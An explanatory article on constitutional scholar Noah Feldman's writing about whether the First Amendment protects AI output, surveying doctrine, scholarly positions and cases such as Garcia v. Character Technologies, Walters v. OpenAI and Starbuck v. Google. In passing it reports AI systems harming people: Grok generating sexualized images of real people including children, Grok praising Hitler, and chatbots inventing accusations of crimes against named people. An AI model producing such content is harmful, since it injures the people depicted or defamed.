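# Noah Feldman on the First Amendment and speech by AI systems

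## Feldman's work on free speech and AI, and the law it draws on

Noah Feldman (born 1970) is an American constitutional scholar at Harvard University and a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. He writes on the Supreme Court, law and religion, free speech and the regulation of artificial intelligence. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. Feldman's work on speech and his work on AI overlap on the question of whether the amendment also limits what government may do about AI output, meaning the text, images or sound that a generative AI system produces in answer to a user. American courts have only begun to take up this question.

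AI companies already invoke the First Amendment in court. OpenAI raised it as a defense when the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued the company over his suicide, and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building Grok is an expressive act. Stanger and Schneier (2026) describe both filings and object to them in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*. The law is still unclear. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, recounts that in 2025 the first court to face the issue said it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the case then settled.

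Feldman came to the subject as a teacher of constitutional law. He studied at Harvard, Oxford and Yale Law School, then clerked for Supreme Court Justice David Souter. He taught at New York University before joining the law faculty at Harvard in 2007, and has taught classes on the First Amendment there. He has written a regular Bloomberg column since 2012. In October 2025 Harvard appointed him a University Professor, its highest faculty honor. He said at the time that he was writing a book on why being human matters in the age of AI.

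### What he has written about AI

Feldman's known work on AI and speech consists of three newspaper columns on AI and the law, from 2023, 2024 and 2026. Only the 2026 column takes a position on the First Amendment. Regional newspapers reprint his Bloomberg columns under their own headlines, so one column can appear under two or three titles and be mistaken for several.

The earliest of the three, *Regulating AI Will Be Essential. And Complicated*, was published by Bloomberg on April 2, 2023. Feldman predicted that calls for a pause in AI development would fail, and then asked who should regulate the technology. His answers range from a government takeover of the industry, if AI threatens human survival, to ordinary lawsuits. Some of the rules he considers could restrict what an AI system may tell its users, but the column does not discuss free speech, so it does not show that he thinks the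 Constitution permits such restrictions.

On January 2, 2024, Feldman published a column on the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, which one newspaper headlined *The New York Times has an edge in suit against OpenAI* (2024). The column deals with copyright, not free speech.

Feldman's most important column on this subject is *Grok Fakes Are Digital Assault. Make Them a Crime* (February 13, 2026). He wrote it after Grok had generated and posted millions of sexualized images of real people, including children. He asked Congress to widen the Take It Down Act, a 2025 statute against posting intimate deepfakes, to cover any misappropriation of a person's likeness. In a reprint titled *Grok's digital fakes of real people are criminal assault*, he calls himself "a strong defender of First Amendment rights" and writes that AI-generated text and pictures should get "the same protection as any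 other forms of speech or expression." He then makes an exception for taking another person's image. This passage is the main evidence of his position on speech by AI systems, but it is weak support for a general theory of chatbots because it comes from an opinion column about fake photographs.

Feldman has no known column devoted to the suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, or to Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for information provided by others. He also has none on government pressure against supposedly "woke" AI, or on the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon.

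### His work for technology companies

Feldman has advised some of the companies that would be affected by how the First Amendment applies to AI speech. In 2021 he and Seth Berman founded Ethical Compass Advisors, a consultancy that helps technology companies with ethical decisions and whose clients have included Meta, eBay and TikTok. From 2021 to 2023 he was an outside consultant to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and helped design its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust, which Anthropic announced in September 2023, has five trustees with no financial stake in the company and is meant to balance the company's pursuit of profit with the public benefit.

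He disclosed part of this in the 2023 column. The Star Tribune reprint, *How to regulate AI?* (2023), includes a note that he advises "a number of companies that are involved in AI, including Meta", with no other company named. Readers can reasonably keep these ties in mind, because a broad constitutional right for AI output would make laws against AI companies harder to defend, which would suit his clients. But he accepts in the 2023 column that criminal penalties, fines and damages may all be necessary for AI, and he calls for a new crime in the Grok column. An industry advocate would not be expected to take either position, although Grok's maker competes with both Meta and Anthropic.

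Feldman's best-known institutional design is the Oversight Board at Facebook (now Meta). In 2018 he suggested to Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive at the company, that it needed something like a supreme court, an independent body to review its decisions about which posts to remove. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved the plan that November. The company announced the board's first twenty members in May 2020. The board issued its first five decisions in January 2021, overturning Facebook in four of them.

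Although the board resembles a court, it applies the company's own content rules rather than the First Amendment, and reads them together with a corporate human rights policy that draws on United Nations principles. In April 2021, it upheld Facebook's removal of a user's video of a child meeting adults in traditional Dutch holiday costume, two of them white people with their faces painted black. It did so because blackface is a common racist trope even where the custom has no racist intent. An American state that fined the user for the same video would almost certainly lose in court. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that government may not punish expression because it offends, and in *Matal v. Tam* (2017) it struck down even a rule that denied trademark registration to disparaging names.

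### Whom the First Amendment binds

The contrast follows from the amendment's text, which says that "Congress shall make no law ... abridging the freedom of speech." The moderator of a panel on AI speech held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) opened by reading the whole sentence aloud, and then his wife's reaction to the topic: "But it's not people?" The amendment names only Congress, but since the 1920s the Supreme Court has applied the same limit to the states, and it covers governors, agencies and city councils as well as legislatures.

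The First Amendment also limits courts. When a jury awards damages to one private person against another for something the defendant said, the state will collect the award by force. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court therefore treated a damages award for defamation as government action. Without that rule, tort liability, the duty to pay damages for harm caused by a wrong such as negligence or defamation, would raise no First Amendment question. The rule matters in practice to AI developers. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against them, and warns that broad liability would lead them to restrict their models' output.

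A developer that decides on its own to train its chatbot to refuse jokes about politicians violates nobody's First Amendment rights. The developer may also have a First Amendment right to set that policy. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a social media platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. How far that reasoning extends to chatbots is disputed.

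### Coverage, protection and the two levels of scrutiny

Once government has acted, a court has to decide whether the law restricts speech in the constitutional sense, a question lawyers call coverage. Coverage does not match the everyday meaning of "speech." The First Amendment covers burning a flag in protest, which uses no words, but courts apply antitrust law to competitors who agree on a price without any free speech test, even though the agreement is made in words. In *Dallas v. Stanglin* (1989), the Court held that the amendment does not cover recreational dancing by teenagers in a dance hall either. Where there is no coverage, a law usually needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, which nearly every law has.

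Speech is covered if a law restricting it must pass a First Amendment test, and it is protected if the law fails that test. Writers on AI often use "protected" for both ideas, which makes some disagreements look sharper than they are and hides others. Alexander Tsesis of Florida State University asks whether AI output is "covered," according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026). Salib's *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) uses "protected" in its title, but its central argument, that nobody communicates when a chatbot produces text, is about coverage. Feldman's sentence in the Grok column also uses "protection," and it presupposes coverage, since speech that the amendment did not cover could hardly get the same protection as everything else.

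The test depends on whether a law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies because of what someone says, while a content-neutral law applies whatever the message and typically governs when, where or how people speak. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a town code that let political signs be larger, and stay up longer, than signs directing people to a church service. The code was content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which limit applied. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Court upheld a New York City rule that made performers at a park bandshell use the city's sound equipment and technician. The rule was content-neutral because it applied to every band, whatever its lyrics.

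In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) also distinguishes content-based laws that single out a viewpoint from those that restrict a whole subject without taking a side. A ban on chatbots that oppose a war targets a viewpoint, while a ban on chatbots that discuss the war at all is content-based but viewpoint-neutral. A cap on the number of messages a chatbot may send after midnight is content-neutral. Courts regard viewpoint discrimination as the most serious of these restrictions because it lets officials favor their own side in a public debate.

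Most content-based laws must pass strict scrutiny, though laws on commercial advertising, the main exception, face a milder test. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, so the law fails if a less restrictive one would work. FIRE, a free speech advocacy group, calls this the most demanding test in constitutional law and applies it to state laws on political deepfakes. Few statutes survive it, though a Florida rule barring judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money did in 2015. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which governments often satisfy. Such a law must serve an important interest and burden speech not much more than that interest requires.

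A few narrowly defined categories of speech fall largely outside these tests, including defamation, incitement, true threats, fraud, obscenity and sexual images of real children. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), for example, incitement covers only speech that is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it, so general praise of violence usually doesn't qualify. The categories matter for AI because legislatures and courts can use them to restrict or penalize some AI output even if the First Amendment covers AI output in general. Lyons (2026) builds on them in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* to argue that chatbots can have constitutional protection without being immune from liability. The Supreme Court is reluctant to add categories, and in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) it refused to create one for depictions of animal cruelty.

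### One statute, step by step

Suppose a state legislature passes this law: "No company shall offer the public a chatbot that criticizes the governor. The penalty is $1,000 for each answer." A company challenges it in court.

The judge first asks who has acted. A legislature has, so the First Amendment applies. If the company itself had told its chatbot not to criticize the governor, the case would end at once. The case would be harder if the governor's staff had phoned the company and threatened to cancel its state contracts unless the criticism stopped. There would be no statute to challenge, but the government would still have acted. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the officials' behalf.

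The next question is whether the First Amendment covers the chatbot's answers. The state has its best argument here, because a chatbot has no rights and perhaps no human meant to say what it produced. The company can reply that its own choices shaped the answers. It can also rely on the public's right as listeners to receive information and ideas, whatever their source. In his article, Sunstein holds that limits on AI may raise serious First Amendment issues when they affect human speakers or readers, which helps the company because the governor's constituents are human readers. If the court still found no coverage, the state would need only a legitimate purpose, though it is doubtful that sparing an official from criticism would qualify.

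If the court finds coverage, it checks the excluded categories. The state could not justify the statute as a ban on defamation, because it forbids all criticism, including true statements ("the governor vetoed the school budget, which left three districts short of money") and plain opinion ("the veto was a mistake"), and neither is defamatory. The legislature could not save the law by limiting it to defamatory criticism of the governor, either. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Court explained that government may outlaw libel, but may not outlaw only the libel that is critical of the government.

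The law is content-based, because an inspector has to read each answer to know whether a penalty is due. It also discriminates by viewpoint, because it allows a chatbot to praise the governor but not to criticize the governor. The state must therefore meet strict scrutiny, and it has no compelling interest in protecting a politician from criticism. If the state instead claims an interest in accurate information, the law is not narrowly tailored, since it bans accurate answers along with false ones and the governor can already sue over a damaging lie. In such a suit the governor would have to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and that standard is difficult to apply to a machine.

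The analysis would change if the statute instead required companies to get a state official's approval before a chatbot could answer any question about the governor. That law would be a prior restraint, a rule that requires permission before speaking or forbids speech in advance, and courts presume such rules invalid. The analysis would also change if the statute instead required every chatbot to pause for ten minutes after three hours of continuous use, whatever the conversation was about. That law would be content-neutral. The state might well succeed in defending it, but it would have to show an important interest, such as the health of heavy users, and explain why a pause of that length does not burden speech much more than the interest requires.

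## Whether AI output is protected speech

Feldman thinks AI output is protected speech, except when it takes another person's likeness. In the Grok column of February 13, 2026, he asked for "the same protection" that other speech gets, but he gave no reasons and, more importantly, did not say whose speech AI output is. No American court is known to have held that a chatbot has constitutional rights of its own, so anyone who defends its output in court has to identify somebody else whose rights the law restricts. That could be the company that trained the system, the user who prompts it or the person who reads the answer.

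Feldman has discussed only the company at length, in a July 2024 column about social media that The Korea Times (2024) reprinted as *Supreme Court social media ruling is a free-speech landmark*. The column supplies premises that the Grok column lacks. Feldman wrote that a platform exercises editorial discretion when it decides which posts to carry, as a newspaper does, and that it keeps its protection when an algorithm carries out those decisions. He added that AI "is itself a set of algorithms," and that the companies behind the main public language models already set them to follow content rules. He concluded that the First Amendment protects "the act of curation." But curation means choosing among things that other people have written, and a chatbot produces new text. Feldman did not extend his conclusion to generated text until 2026, and he gave no argument for doing so.

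### *Moody v. NetChoice* and human choice

The 2024 column was about *Moody v. NetChoice*. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or restrict users' posts, after complaints that the platforms censored conservatives. *The AI Attenuation Problem* (Newman, 2025) recounts that the Eleventh Circuit upheld an injunction against Florida's law, while the Fifth Circuit did not consider the platforms' moderation to be speech. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because neither court had examined everything the laws applied to. In the majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan still explained why curation is expression, relying partly on *Hurley* (1995), in which the organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade won the right to exclude a gay group.

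Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who supplied the fifth vote for that part of the opinion, asked in a separate opinion whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave the tool to determine what is hateful. She did not answer, but she worried that technology may weaken the connection between a decision about content and any person's judgment. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt, noting that programmers often do not understand the reasons for their models' outputs. Four of the nine justices have therefore suggested that automation could change the result, which makes *Moody* a less secure basis for protecting AI speech than Feldman's column implies.

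Kagan had set aside algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online." Feldman replied that in his work advising platforms he had never encountered an algorithm that ignored content rules, and that a company with one could protect it by adding a component that considered those rules.

Illinois has since alleged that TikTok runs an algorithm of this kind. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, the state's complaint describes a recommendation system that aims solely to keep users engaged, regardless of subject matter, and the suit survived TikTok's motion to dismiss on First Amendment grounds. A judge takes the allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling does not show that Feldman was wrong about how the algorithms work. His suggested fix is more doubtful. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the opinion as treating curation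 as expressive when it enforces a platform's content guidelines, and as placing a substantial burden on the platform to show that anything else qualifies. On that reading, only the added component of the algorithm would be expressive.

The difficulty is greater for chatbots. A content rule can explain why a model refuses to give instructions for a bomb, but it explains very little about what the model says when asked whether Napoleon was a good general, an answer that nobody at the company wrote, read or approved.

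### The AI system

The argument for giving an AI system rights of its own starts with corporations, which are not human either but whose political spending the Supreme Court protected in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Jotwell, where legal scholars review recent scholarship, describes an article arguing that free speech doctrine pays little attention to whether speakers are human, and that protection may require only that people benefit in the background. The article adds that a much stronger AI might one day show enough signs of personhood to hold speech rights directly.

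The weakness of the analogy between corporations and AI models is that a corporation is a legal form through which people act together, while a model is something those people make. A speaker in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* ties free speech to natural persons who take part in a constitutional republic, and concludes that AI systems should not have the right. The closest judicial precedent is a humorous opinion, *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which the owners of Blackie the Talking Cat objected to paying for a business license to exhibit him. The Eleventh Circuit declined to consider Blackie's own free speech claim because a cat is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights.

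Alexander Tsesis gives a philosophical version of the objection. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he writes that language models entirely lack intentionality and reason, and that this bears on whether the First Amendment covers their output. This is a strong argument against a right held by the machine, but a weaker one against covering AI output at all, because a human reader can have an interest in a text that no conscious being wrote.

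In an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Norton on Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution* (2026), Helen Norton of the University of Colorado assumes that no human speaker can be found, which would end the matter under Tsesis's argument, and that AI output counts as speech anyway. She then asks how existing rules would apply. Only some of those rules depend on the speaker being human. Rules that require proof of a culpable state of mind would be hard to apply, since a model may not have a state of mind.

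Feldman has not claimed that AI systems have rights. He describes AI as a set of algorithms that companies configure, which fits better with treating it as a tool for someone else's speech.

### The company

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), agree that current AI programs have no constitutional rights. They argue that the First Amendment may still protect the output through the rights of the programs' creators, though they think users' rights are probably more significant.

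The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has produced the fullest statements of the company's claim. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic sued, and *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) supported the company, with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others joining the brief. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* argues that Claude works only because Anthropic gives it editorial directions, that those directions are expressive, and that Claude's responses therefore resemble a publication with human editors.

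Anthropic's complaint relies mainly on the theory that the government retaliated against the company for speaking about AI safety. That theory does not require a court to decide whether Claude's output is speech. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden 2026) proposes another claim based on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a website designer to create wedding sites that contradicted her beliefs. If building a model is similarly expressive, an order to rebuild it compels speech.

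An AI company's claim to First Amendment protection is strongest for the documents that set out how its model should behave, because people write them and they contain opinions about honesty, harm and politics. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. That does not mean every answer the model later gives is also the company's speech.

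Salib (2024) rejects that further step. He argues that a video game is designed to convey particular things to its players, while a general chatbot is designed to be able to produce almost anything, including opinions its makers have never considered or would reject. He compares the chatbot to a child, whose remarks do not express the thoughts of the parents who raised her. The analogy works well for the answer about Napoleon, but less well where a company has trained a model to take a specific position, such as refusing to rank religions. That company is more like a parent who speaks through a child by telling her exactly what to say.

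The companies have also weakened their own claim. Stanger and Schneier point out that when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's name. But in a later filing in Colorado, xAI claimed Grok's output as protected speech. OpenAI raised a First Amendment defense in the same document in which it said ChatGPT comes "as is," without any promise of accuracy. These positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a newspaper can print a disclaimer and keep its rights, but they make it harder to believe that either company stands behind each answer as its own message.

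Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said on the 2026 Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive. She rejected both the view that everything is speech and the view that nothing is. A court that followed her would have to examine the particular design choice that a law restricts. This approach fits the reasoning in *Moody* better than a general rule would, but it would give companies and legislatures little certainty in advance.

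The argument based on the company's choices is closest to Feldman's. He wrote in 2024 that it seemed "obvious" to him that curated feeds are expressive, because a platform intends them to give users a certain experience and set it apart from competitors. An AI company could make the same argument about a chatbot's personality, though Feldman himself has not.

### The user

A person who uses a chatbot to write a campaign leaflet and then hands it out is speaking. The government also cannot evade the First Amendment by targeting the tools people use to speak. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink newspapers used. A special tax on chatbots that draft political leaflets would be open to a similar challenge.

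Most people who consult a chatbot are asking it something. Salib observes that when one person asks another a question, the answer is not the asker's speech, and he sees no reason to treat a chatbot's answer differently. Whether the output is the user's speech therefore depends on how much the user contributed. Someone who writes a letter and has the model correct the grammar is plainly the author, but a user who types "write me a poem" has contributed little beyond the choice of form and may become a speaker only by publishing the poem.

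Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* advises journalists that using generative AI exposes them to new legal risks, and that opinions currently differ on whether the First Amendment protects the output. When a human chooses to publish that output, the journalist should prevail in most such cases, because a newspaper's decision to print an article is itself expression.

Feldman (2025) described free speech on social media as a right of users and the platform "to speak jointly and without government censorship." He was writing about posts that people compose. The same idea could apply to an image that a user requests and a company's model draws. Feldman's Grok column dealt with such images, but he has not applied the idea to them. The EFF, the digital rights group that joined the Anthropic brief, does argue that chatbot output can reflect the expressive choices of both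 creators and users, and that it also involves users' right to receive information.

### The listener

If protection rests on the listener's right, a court does not have to identify an author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), consumers challenged a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, and the Court struck it down. *The Listener's First Amendment* considers the pharmacy case the better authority for chatbots. The pharmacists' motive was openly commercial, and the Court gave weight to the consumer's interest in the information.

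Corbin Barthold relies heavily on this right. In TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), he places chatbots in a long line of disturbing speech that the Supreme Court has protected. In the announcement, TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, he said, "Attacks on AI-generated speech are attacks on you." Barthold has since moved to NetChoice, the industry group that brought the *Moody* litigation. Daniel Lyons reaches a similar conclusion, drawing on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gave video games full protection even though they were a new and interactive medium.

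The speakers in all these cases were human. Foreign publishers wrote the propaganda, pharmacists set the prices and designers wrote the games. *The Listener's First Amendment* replies that neither *Lamont* nor the pharmacy case depended on the speaker having his own First Amendment claim. That reading of the two decisions is correct, but it does not settle whether they extend to AI output, because the Court had no occasion to consider a message without a human author.

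Sunstein and Salib disagree less here than their conclusions suggest, since neither relies on rights held by the machine. Sunstein thinks an effect on human readers can be enough to raise a serious First Amendment issue. Salib also grants listeners some protection, but a weaker kind that he thinks would not block safety laws. Their dispute is largely about how strictly courts should review government restrictions when only the reader has rights.

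Supreme Court decisions since 2024 give Salib some support. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users who objected to federal pressure on platforms claimed a right to hear the posts the platforms had removed. The Court called the theory "startlingly broad" and required listeners to have a concrete connection to a particular speaker. In January 2025 it unanimously upheld the law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although about 170 million Americans used the app. The LPE Project's *The TikTok Ban and the Limits of the First Amendment* criticizes the Court for applying a very deferential form of intermediate scrutiny and notes that seven justices doubted whether the law had to satisfy even that standard. The Court relied heavily on concerns about national security and data collection, so the case is an imperfect guide to a law about chatbot answers.

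Feldman has not used the listener's right in his known writing on AI. That right would support his sentence in the Grok column better than anything in the *Moody* column does, because a reader can have the same interest in a text whether a person or a model produced it.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first serious test of the listener's right came in Florida. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, including one modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Bomboy (2025) described the question before the court as whether chatbots have some of the speech rights of people. The company argued more narrowly that the case should be dismissed because its users had a First Amendment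 right to receive the chatbot's words, and it compared the chatbot to the computer-generated characters in video games.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company behind Character.AI could assert its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" at that stage. In her view, the company had listed other media that the First Amendment covers without explaining why words that a language model strings together should be covered too. She allowed most of the claims to proceed.

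Critics responded quickly. FIRE filed a brief urging immediate review by a higher court. Clay Calvert, writing for the think tank AEI, argued that the output is speech and warned that a final ruling otherwise would deter companies from developing AI tools if other courts followed it. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional scholarship, concluded that the First Amendment may cover some algorithmic speech even if it does not cover every output.

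The ruling decided less than either side's reaction suggests. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output was speech, but did not rule that it wasn't. The judge could have returned to the question once the parties had produced evidence about how the model worked, but the case settled in early 2026. A trial court's order also does not bind other courts. No ruling later in 2026 is known to have gone further. The Columbia Journalism Review column found no concrete precedent in July, and Lensing (2026), in *Silicon Speech*, describes three First Amendment experts still debating the basic question at Vanderbilt in November.

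### How far the listener argument reaches

If a reader's interest in information were enough for First Amendment coverage, the principle would be hard to confine to chatbots. Fuel gauges, blood tests and navigation systems also inform people. A state rule on the accuracy of gas pumps would raise a free speech issue, and so would many ordinary safety standards.

One answer is Lyons's distinction between protection and immunity. The gas pump rule would survive easily even if a court applied a First Amendment test to it. But governments would then have to defend routine regulations in court, and some judges would strike down useful ones. It would be better to base the limit on the kind of output. Unlike a fuel gauge, a chatbot that explains a war or writes a satire does what books and newspapers do. Some output would still be hard to classify, such as a chemical formula or a working piece of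 malicious code.

Because of those cases, Salib wants the argument to fail, or at least carry little weight. He expects safety laws to address dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and he argues that, for technical reasons, effective laws must limit what AI systems can output. If courts treated every such limit as a restriction on fully protected speech, legislatures might be unable to act until after a disaster. Salib also reports Lawrence Lessig's view that an "unthinking application" of present doctrine would probably protect AI output, which Lessig considers a reason to rethink the doctrine.

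Denying First Amendment protection to AI output risks letting officials control what chatbots tell people. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that such control is the real alternative to treating output as speech. In Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, repeats Volokh's hypothetical example of a Florida law against ChatGPT answers that criticize the governor. FIRE gives a real example of official pressure. In 2025, Missouri's attorney general threatened AI companies because chatbots had placed Donald Trump last in a ranking of recent presidents on antisemitism, though he filed no lawsuit. FIRE argues that if the First Amendment did not apply, nothing would stop officials from dictating the answers.

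Even if a court held that the First Amendment does not cover AI output, it could still extend the rule against one-sided bans in *R.A.V.* to that output. The people who wrote a company's guidelines would keep their own rights, as would anyone who quoted a chatbot's answer in public. But no court has yet extended *R.A.V.* in this way, and an official who wanted friendlier answers could try something subtler than an open ban on criticism, such as an accuracy standard that his own agency interprets.

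## Who is liable when a chatbot defames or harms someone

Feldman discusses who should pay most fully in a short passage near the end of his April 2023 column on regulating AI. After considering prison terms, fines and a new federal agency, he turns to lawsuits, which he calls "the lightest-touch mode of regulation." American tort law requires anyone who makes or sells a technology to take "reasonable care," and people can sue if a company's failure to do so harms them. The company has to weigh costs against benefits and spend as much as is reasonably necessary to prevent foreseeable harm, and a court may later decide that it got the balance wrong.

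The method is light because nobody tells the company exactly what to do. Feldman considers this both the beauty of the system and "its most infuriating aspect." Still, he writes, courts sometimes put a company out of business, so investors must allow for the risk of massive damages in every investment. Bankruptcy law and limited liability protect them from part of the loss.

Lawyers often express the cost-benefit test as a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a fact-checking filter would cost a chatbot company $2 million a year and prevent forty false accusations that would each do $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $4 million, so the company is negligent if it leaves the filter out. But the filter may also block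 true answers, and the company has a reason to block too much because it owes damages only for false answers, not for missing ones.

Feldman does not discuss this problem, or free speech generally, in the column, and he has no known writing on defamation or misinformation by AI. He did write about libel in July 2021, when Justice Neil Gorsuch joined Justice Clarence Thomas in asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the decision that makes it very hard for public figures to win libel suits. Feldman (2021), in *Accounting for social media could change libel law*, called this "a sign of hard times for traditional free-speech values." He evidently counts *Sullivan* among those values, but he was not writing about AI-generated statements.

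### A false accusation of embezzlement

The National Constitution Center's *Artificial Intelligence, Defamation, and New Speech Frontiers* (2023) introduced *Walters v. OpenAI* as the first AI defamation suit. It began when Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), ChatGPT first answered that it could not read the document. After repeated attempts, it produced a summary that named Mark Walters, a syndicated radio host, as a treasurer accused of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with that lawsuit. He sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company without a trial.

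To win, the host must show that the company published a false and damaging statement of fact about him, and that it was at fault. A statement counts as published if it reaches one person other than the host, so an answer in a private chat can count. If the host typed the question himself and nobody else saw the answer, he has no claim. A chatbot may word its answers differently for each user, so his own screenshot does not prove what anyone else read.

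Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, faces that problem in his suit against Google. He complains of 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including accusations that he committed sexual assault and joined the January 6 riot at the Capitol. He says that two people asked him about such claims, and he cites an output from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot he called a habitual liar. In July, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* because Delaware's rules only require a complaint to describe something possible. The judge acknowledged that proving who received the statements may be hard.

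The accusation in the embezzlement example is easy to prove false, but the company can argue that no reasonable reader would have taken it as a statement of fact. This was the first ground for the judgment in *Walters*. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invents things and had seen repeated warnings, and the lawsuit he asked about was more recent than the model's data. He established within ninety minutes that the accusation was false. Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) observes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, all lawsuits of this kind are moot.

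Later rulings make that outcome less likely. Adams held that Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement, and that Google could not rely on a disclaimer before producing evidence of what users saw. A German court went further in 2026. According to Connor of the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the judges rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly, and ordered the company to stop spreading false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Google said it would appeal, and German courts do not apply the First Amendment. Still, a general warning should not be enough in principle, because a newspaper could not escape libel suits by printing "may contain mistakes" under its name.

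If Walters is a private person, he usually has to prove negligence, which is the test Feldman describes. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent facts. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. A better-prepared plaintiff could name a specific precaution, such as checking accusations of crime against a source before displaying them, and show that it was affordable. Goldman points out that comparison with industry standards favors OpenAI, because it is large enough to effectively set them.

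The host must then prove damage. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who prove only negligence in a matter of public concern can recover for actual injury but cannot collect presumed or punitive damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, has a better claim to actual damage. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes customers who canceled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general, though no such suit existed. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that the case then moved to federal court and that Wolf River asked to have it sent back.

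### Whose state of mind counts

A public figure must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The judge in *Walters* treated the host as a public figure, partly because he claimed 1.2 million listeners for each fifteen-minute segment. Actual malice concerns what a defendant knew or suspected when the statement was published. The chatbot is not a defendant and may not know anything, and the engineers who built it never saw the sentence about the host. RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Can AI be sued for defamation?* (2024), says defamation law's fault rules assume "a real human speaker with a real human state of mind."

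As Adams explained, courts already require a plaintiff suing an organization to trace actual malice to the person or people responsible for the publication, and hostility by the company as a whole is not enough. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer to Riehl would probably be false, and OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors.

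Volokh's solution, in the same Columbia Journalism Review article, depends on notice. He thinks a company is acting with reckless disregard for the truth if someone tells it that its program is producing a specific libel and it does nothing. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the outputs he is suing over. Starbuck had complained publicly as early as 2023, and a Google employee who tried to help him later wrote that she had failed and had resigned. Adams accepted that the people responsible might have received the letters and ignored them, though nobody had shown the court what the letters said.

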